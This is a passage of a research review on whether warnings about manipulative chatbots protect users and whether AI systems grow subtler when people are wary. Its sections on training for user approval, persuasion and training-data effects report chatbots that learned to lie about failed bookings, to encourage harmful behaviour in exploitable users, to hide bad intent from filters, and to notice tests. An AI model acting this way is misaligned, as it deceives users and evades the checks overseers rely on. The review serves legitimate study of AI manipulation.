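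*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lingering influence in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. People read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video in which a witness named a local politician as the driver. Those who had read a warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false still rated the politician as more guilty than people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had past convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

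Viewers were not entirely unreasonable to let the video influence them a little. A video that is "likely to be false" might still be true, and people who hadn't seen it had no reason to suspect the politician.

### Alerts at the moment of manipulation

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, an animated dog that sits beside a chat window and barks when it detects manipulation. They tested it on 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris with a chatbot and then researched a presentation about social media. They instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants in 10 of its 28 messages, for example by flattering them, claiming to have human memories, or describing one hotel much more warmly than another. After each of these 10 messages, participants decided whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion. They could also flag any message that seemed manipulative.

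Two groups read a briefing about the tactics before the chat, and one of these groups also wrote a manipulative message. Two other groups had no briefing but got alerts during the chat. One could dismiss the alerts, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative messages flagged | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
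| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts they could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all groups, 80 percent of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. Only the dismissible alerts significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. Half of the people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of those who got these alerts.

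The briefings probably did help, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues didn't plan the comparison that suggests this. By a rough calculation, the share of suggestions people followed was about 12 points lower in the two briefing groups combined than in the group without help, with a margin of error of about 8 points. With only 30 people in each group, the study is too small to show that briefings are useless or that alerts work better.

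The alerts changed what people did without leading them to flag more manipulation afterwards, which is the reverse of what happened with the flattery warnings. But flagging is a poor measure of what people noticed, because someone may spot a trick and not bother to flag it, especially if an alert has already marked the message.

Participants followed 77 percent of the suggestions that came with flattery, more than for any other tactic, and flagged only 4 percent of the flattering messages. They flagged claims of human memories most often, at 14 percent, but still followed 73 percent of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged unrequested topics and harmful suggestions least, at 2 percent each. These figures don't show that flattery was the most powerful tactic, because nobody received the same suggestions without the compliments, and people may have liked the suggestions themselves.

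The dog also barked at about four messages per person that the researchers had not planned to be manipulative. The figures for how often people followed suggestions cover only the manipulative messages, so they can't show whether false alarms discouraged people from following good advice.

### Noticing a sales pitch, and taking advice

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe two shopping experiments. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where "Sponsored" labels made little difference, fewer than one in four participants noticed the steering. In the other, by Werner and colleagues (*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 2024), even people who correctly identified the steering often chose the promoted product.

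Noticing a sales pitch is therefore different from rejecting it. But as with the sponsored books, following the chatbot wasn't necessarily a mistake.

In *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI* (2025), a British trial with 6,474 participants, Luettgau and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Up to 79 percent then followed its advice, and more than 60 percent did so even when the stakes were high. This trial, too, doesn't show that people should have ignored the advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being, which suggests that it was less valuable than they thought.

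Talking with a flattering chatbot can improve people's decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or deciding how much to share with someone else. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the task with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet on average it moved their choices away from that leaning and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The most likely reason is that even a one-sided conversation raised points they hadn't considered.

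The chatbot's effect did not differ significantly between people who named flattery as a drawback of AI and people who didn't. This comes close to testing whether a background expectation of AI deception protects people. But the chatbot was mostly helping in these tasks, so people had less to resist than they would in a conversation about a quarrel.

### Influence without obvious manipulation

Learning to spot manipulative tactics would protect people best if those tactics caused most of the persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether they did by instructing their model, which always had a covert goal, to use manipulative tactics with some participants but not others. The control group's information cards were also one-sided.

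In the conversations about public policy, an automated judge found tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate people and 8.8 percent when it was not. Both versions of the model changed more people's opinions than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In the finance experiments, the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing preferences but was no better at reversing them. In the health experiments, it reversed more preferences. In all three areas, it failed to get significantly more people than the other version to act, for example by signing a petition or investing a bonus.

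Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since conversations that included them tended to produce less belief change. Conversations in which the model disparaged other people tended to produce more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. A person who could spot every such tactic would still be exposed to ordinary one-sided arguments, which seem to have caused much of the belief change.

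Changes in belief also didn't reliably predict behaviour. On health and policy, the model strengthened the beliefs of fewer people in India than in Britain or the United States, yet Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action. None of these participants received a warning, so the study can't show whether distrust would have helped them.

### Why distrust may not be enough

Flattery may work by making people feel understood, which a warning doesn't change. The flattery labels lowered trust but had no detectable effect on how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Further support comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), in which people discussed personal matters with a chatbot for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to seek advice from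 it, relative to friends and family, than those with a neutral one. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59 percent of this difference, and finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48 percent, so the explanations overlap, and neither figure is proof of a cause. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three chatbots, and 55 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

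People may also think that a warning applies only to others, as the third-person effect would predict. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. The alerts from AI Watchdog give it some indirect support, because they worked better than the flattery labels and concerned a message the user had just received, while the labels only described what the chatbot might do. Timing alone can't explain the difference, since the labels were also visible during the conversation.

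Spearing and colleagues propose that people keep relying on discredited information from deepfakes because it fills a gap in their knowledge. Someone who hears who caused an accident and then rejects that account no longer knows who did it, so they may go back to the discredited answer because they have no other. This fits the results, but neither deepfake study ran the obvious test of offering participants a different culprit. It also doesn't explain the results for flattery, where there was no such gap.

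A simpler possibility is that the flattery labels were too weak. Smith and colleagues tested notices that exposed a chatbot's tactics and hidden motives, and these had far larger effects. They lowered ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations and reduced belief change by 0.50, about 60 percent as much. If the same ratio applied to the flattery labels, which lowered trust and perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18, they would have reduced the chatbot's influence by only about 0.07 to 0.11. The labels reduced how far people felt they had been in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which is in that range. The two experiments used different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that small changes in trust may just produce small changes in influence, and that nothing else may be keeping people who distrust a chatbot from resisting it.

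Even the stronger notices changed people's opinions of the chatbot more than their intention to use its advice, which fell by 0.52 standard deviations. People who got the notices challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent of their messages. About 40 percent of their messages contained no resistance at all, although some of those were sent before the first notice.

### Why warnings worked better in politics

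The most important difference is probably that the political chatbots usually argued against what people believed, while the flattering chatbot agreed with them. A warning can prompt people to raise objections they already have, but someone told they were right to be angry with a friend would have to argue against themselves.

The topic seems to matter less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Marvel and Ju on political discussions with sycophantic AI. Warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence the AI caused. If political topics made warnings effective, the labels should have worked there too.

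A personal stake can also either strengthen or weaken people's resistance to a message. In the older forewarning experiments, students resisted most when a policy would affect them, because they wanted to reject the message. People discussing a quarrel with a chatbot also have a stake, but they want to believe the chatbot when it takes their side.

The warnings also differed in whether they mentioned motives. Orchinik and Rand's warning did, but the flattery labels and DiGiuseppe and Robison's ineffective caution about bias did not. The labels described flattery as a bad habit and mentioned no opponent who stood to gain from it.

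Finally, the political experiments could detect smaller effects because they asked for people's opinions before and after the conversation. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked participants only after the conversation how far they had been in the right. Some participants had presumably behaved well in their conflict and others badly, and those differences could easily hide a small effect of the warning.

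## Evidence on whether AI systems turn subtler when people are wary

Warnings could lose their value if AI systems changed in response to them. Scammers drop stories that stop working, though in Herley's model wariness can push them towards either cruder or better stories. AI systems could become subtler without anyone planning it, by at least three routes.

One way AI systems could become subtler is through selection. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, and customers abandon products they dislike. If people object to obvious manipulation but miss the subtle kind, training and the market could remove the obvious kind and leave the rest. For this to happen, manipulation has to be rewarded, and people have to notice some of it and respond, for example by giving a bad rating or leaving.

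A chatbot could also adapt within a conversation, offering more evidence, dropping the flattery or changing the subject when a user expresses doubt. This requires the doubt to show in what the user writes, and the chatbot to have a goal that the doubt hinders.

Models could also learn from the text they are trained on, which includes stories about treacherous machines and articles about how researchers catch deceptive AI. They could pick up both a tendency to deceive and knowledge of what gives deception away. But these would have to survive the later training that developers use to make models helpful and safe.

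The evidence covers individual steps in these routes, but no study seems to have followed any of them all the way from a warier public to a subtler AI system.

### Training on user approval

The best-known experiments on selection are in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small chatbot, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users played by a language model, which also rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers then adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely.

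The chatbot began manipulating users within a few rounds, though nobody had told it to. In one scenario, users asked it to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use and gave good ratings when it encouraged them to give in, so it learned to do that.

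Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users harder to exploit. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told users apart by clues in their background descriptions, even when those descriptions didn't say who was gullible. This chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Users who punish manipulation would be safe from such a system, but they couldn't tell from their own conversations that it was harming other people.

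The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. More generally, penalising visible signs of bad intent can teach a model to hide them.

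This is a clear example of a check making manipulation subtler, but the check was an automated judge rather than a wary user, and filtering often reduced harmful behaviour. The researchers also designed some of the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show that approval training can produce harmful behaviour but don't measure how often it does.

El and Zou (2025) later found a similar pattern in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation nearly tripled. This happened even when the models were told to stay truthful. These results are evidence that selection can favour deception,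 but they don't show that the deception became subtler.

Some evidence suggests that real users' ratings can reward harmful replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. Among the conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions got more thumbs-up than average.

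That is the condition selection requires, but people who rate conversations may be unusual, and the researchers measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. Developers also now often supplement human ratings with written principles, which could weaken the pressure to please users. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, it also sometimes preferred the replies with more potential for harm.

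### Does subtlety pay?

A company that sells through a chatbot has to weigh how many sales subtle promotion brings in against how much trouble it avoids. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives figures for both, because one group of shoppers talked to chatbots told to promote the sponsored books without being noticed.

| What the chatbot did | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing any bias |
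|---|---|---|
| Listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 10.7% |
| Promoted them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Promoted them to shoppers who had a warning and saw labels | 55.5% | 39.9% |
| Promoted them and hid it | 40.7% | 14.6% |

When the chatbots hid their promotion of sponsored books, the increase in sales from promotion shrank by about three-fifths. They were less likely to link sponsored books to the shopper's tastes, and their descriptions of the other books were no longer so noticeably flat. Both tactics had helped sell the sponsored books, or were at least correlated with higher sales.

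If every shopper who noticed a bias had left without choosing a book, and noticing were unrelated to which book people preferred, open promotion would still have sold sponsored books to about 48 percent of unwarned shoppers, compared with 35 percent for hidden promotion. With the warning and labels, open promotion would have dropped to 33 percent, and hiding the promotion might have become the better strategy. In reality, the warned shoppers didn't leave, and more than half chose a sponsored book, which gives a seller little reason to become subtler.

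This calculation covers a single purchase. A company that expects customers to return could lose much more when they discover manipulation, so it might switch to subtle promotion sooner. But shoppers were less likely to fall for the subtle chatbot's promotion than the open one's. If wariness did push sellers towards hidden promotion, fewer people might therefore fall for it, even though fewer might notice it.

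### Persuading with facts

The largest study of persuasive chatbots suggests that the most effective approach is already unobtrusive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. They randomly assigned the models one of eight sets of instructions. Some used psychological techniques, such as storytelling or appealing to the listener's moral values. One told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and another just told it to be as persuasive as it could.

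The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Appeals to participants' moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Giving the model personal information about participants, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it, added only about 0.4 points on average.

The more persuasive models made more factual claims. Each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could explain part of this association. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the persuasive effect remained a month later.

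The researchers also trained a model on real people's reactions in more than 56,000 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, then had it choose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. For the open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points. The chosen replies contained more factual claims, and a slightly smaller share of them were accurate.

Accuracy sometimes fell much further. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, and six or seven of them were inaccurate. But the errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but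 was no more persuasive.

A chatbot that lists 22 statistics in a helpful tone doesn't look sinister, so people watching for a sinister machine may not suspect it. They would have to check the statistics, and few people have time to check 22 during a conversation.

Facts were more effective, but wariness didn't push these models towards them, because participants received no warning and the researchers chose the instructions. Selection for persuasion could therefore produce systems that are hard to recognise as manipulative even if the public became no warier. But much of this persuasion may be legitimate, since reasonable people should change their minds in response to accurate evidence.

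Warnings can also reduce the effect of a chatbot that relies on facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the fact-heavy instructions from this study, and telling people about the chatbot's intent still halved its effect. Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned the chatbot in their housing experiment to use either facts or emotional appeals. The effect of the warnings did not vary significantly across these strategies and the topics in their second experiment.

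A simulation helps explain why knowing about a bias doesn't remove all its influence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a perfectly rational user who is unsure about something, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a fact. A flattering chatbot picks whichever fact best supports what the user just said.

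Some simulated users became 99 percent sure of the false answer even when the chatbot could state only true facts. Users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them, and who kept estimating how much, were misled less often but were still vulnerable. Chandra and colleagues compare this with a prosecutor who can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows the strategy. However, the simulated users couldn't check other sources of information, as real people can.

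### Responding to a doubtful user

Chatbots can respond to doubt without special training, because they read what the user writes. In Gressel and colleagues' trial of AI-run romance scams, for example, the AI talked one volunteer out of their suspicion. It is less clear how systematically this happens.

Two papers describe training models to persuade other AI models. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) found that no single psychological strategy always worked best, and that a model became more persuasive when it learned to choose a strategy to suit the context. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a model received rewards based on how a simulated listener's beliefs changed during the conversation. It learned to find out what the listener believed before trying to change it. This approach also worked on simulated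 listeners it hadn't trained with.

A system that works out someone's beliefs before arguing could presumably also work out that they distrust AI and adjust its arguments. Neither paper shows this happening with people.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In this experiment, 616 British adults had spoken conversations with GPT-4o about feminism. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism either had not gone far enough or had gone too far, but did not tell it to persuade anyone. Another AI model then coded whether GPT-4o had responded to the reasons people gave for their own views.

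| Position the model defended | Addressed the reasons of people who agreed | Addressed the reasons of people who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 95.0% | 82.7% |
| Feminism has gone too far | 91.7% | 24.5% |

When the model argued that feminism had gone too far, it mostly avoided addressing opposing arguments. It also hedged and changed the subject more often than when it argued the other side. People found it about equally persuasive on both sides, so the evasion doesn't seem to have put them off.

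But it wasn't very effective. The model moved opinions by about 1 point on an 11-point scale when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and by only 0.4 points when it argued the opposite. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that it was defending a position at odds with its leanings, though it may simply have had fewer good arguments. Either way, the model seems to have been struggling to make its case rather than manipulating people skillfully. Disagreeing about feminism is also different from being suspicious of the chatbot.

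### What models learn from stories about AI

Stories about treacherous machines could affect AI systems as well as people. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying the coverage of AI in the training text. One version was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on similar text, filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

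Each model then answered questions as an AI assistant, choosing between a good and a bad action. In one question, it could build a successor that followed its developers' goals or one that secretly shared the model's own goals. The researchers had written the extra documents to match one set of questions and held back a second set to test whether any effect carried over.

| What the model read | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, separate questions |
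|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI clearly affected the models' choices. But the extra documents about bad behaviour made only a small difference, which didn't carry over to the separate questions. After further training to turn the models into chatbots, the one trained on those documents made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect, and much of it remained after the chatbot training. With instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, the chatbot trained on the good examples made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text.

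These results can't show how much harm the stories do, because the filter also removed news and research about AI. The models were also far smaller than those people normally use. They answered multiple-choice questions instead of interacting with people, and a model that picks the deceptive option may not be good at deceiving anyone.

Commercial models show some signs of the same thing. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that Anthropic found Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training. Anthropic thought the model probably did this because it had read published transcripts from the company's research on deception, and the company took extra steps to remove the behaviour.

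People still disagree about how much this matters in general. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the problem, calls it "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He points out that the misbehaviour that researchers find closely matches what people had predicted online. The models may have learned it from those predictions, but the predictions may have been right anyway, or researchers may find only what they are looking for.

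Training data about detection methods is more relevant to whether AI systems turn subtler than training data about rebellion. According to Transformer, in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in more than 80 percent of cases that it was being tested, while its predecessor inferred this in less than 10 percent. This was probably because Sonnet 4.5 had seen similar tests in training. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for removing discussions of security measures from training data, so that a model would have to work out how to get round them itself and would be more likely to make mistakes that people could catch.

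A model that can recognise a researcher's test may not be able to notice that an ordinary user is suspicious. None of this work measured whether models exposed to more text about deception became better at hiding it from wary people.

### Warned people and unchanged chatbots

The experiments that warned people about chatbots can't show whether AI systems turn subtler when people are wary, because they changed what people knew but not what the chatbot did. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, the server running the chatbot received no information about which notice a person had seen. Orchinik and Rand decided the chatbot's strategy in advance.

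The chatbot behaved the same way with warned and unwarned people, because otherwise the researchers couldn't have told whether the warning or the chatbot caused the difference. But this means the finding that warnings halve persuasion applies to a system that wasn't designed to deal with warned people.

The chatbots could adapt to some extent, because they could read people's objections and answer them. The warnings still worked, so they can apparently protect people in an ordinary back-and-forth conversation. But this doesn't show what would happen if the operator knew about the warning and prepared for it, for example by having the chatbot admit its bias at the start to seem more honest.

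The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes closest to testing whether AI systems turn subtler when people are wary. When sponsored books carried labels, the chatbots sometimes presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Otherwise, they used almost the same tactics as they did without labels. The researchers hadn't trained the chatbots on warned shoppers, though, so the experiment shows only what they did without practice.

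No published experiment seems to have let an AI system learn from, or prepare for, people who had received a warning. Researchers could do this by repeating the selection process used by Hackenburg and colleagues with warned participants, so that the system learned which replies work on them. They could then compare it with an unchanged chatbot, using new participants with and without a warning. If the warning protected people less against the trained system, researchers could tell from its replies whether it had become subtler or had just found better arguments.

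### How wariness could favour honest systems

Wariness might also make AI systems more honest by making deception riskier. In the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the intent disclosure led participants to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against it, while the plain AI label had no such effect. A campaign that expected this reaction might decide against hidden persuasion.

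Some users also withdraw. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed a chatbot flattering them, stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. In the e-book experiment, learning about the promotion afterwards reduced the share of people who kept their book by about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point among people who had used an ordinary search page. The loss is small, but it could add up for a company that depends on returning customers. Salvi and colleagues expect that people may get better at noticing hidden promotion as they become more aware of it.

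The results from the simulated therapy users also partly support this view. The chatbot behaved well with everyone who punished manipulation, so if nearly all users punished it, the chatbot would have few people left to exploit. But users can't punish manipulation they don't notice, and the booking scenario shows what can happen when they can't see a system's failures.

Honest systems benefit only if people can also tell them from deceptive ones. If suspicion harms both kinds equally, an honest developer gains nothing by being honest. The warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made people resist accurate corrections, and the campaign chatbot that people wanted to penalise had made mostly accurate claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit, because an operator could otherwise lie about its purpose. Audits would give users evidence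 of honesty that a deceptive operator couldn't easily fake.
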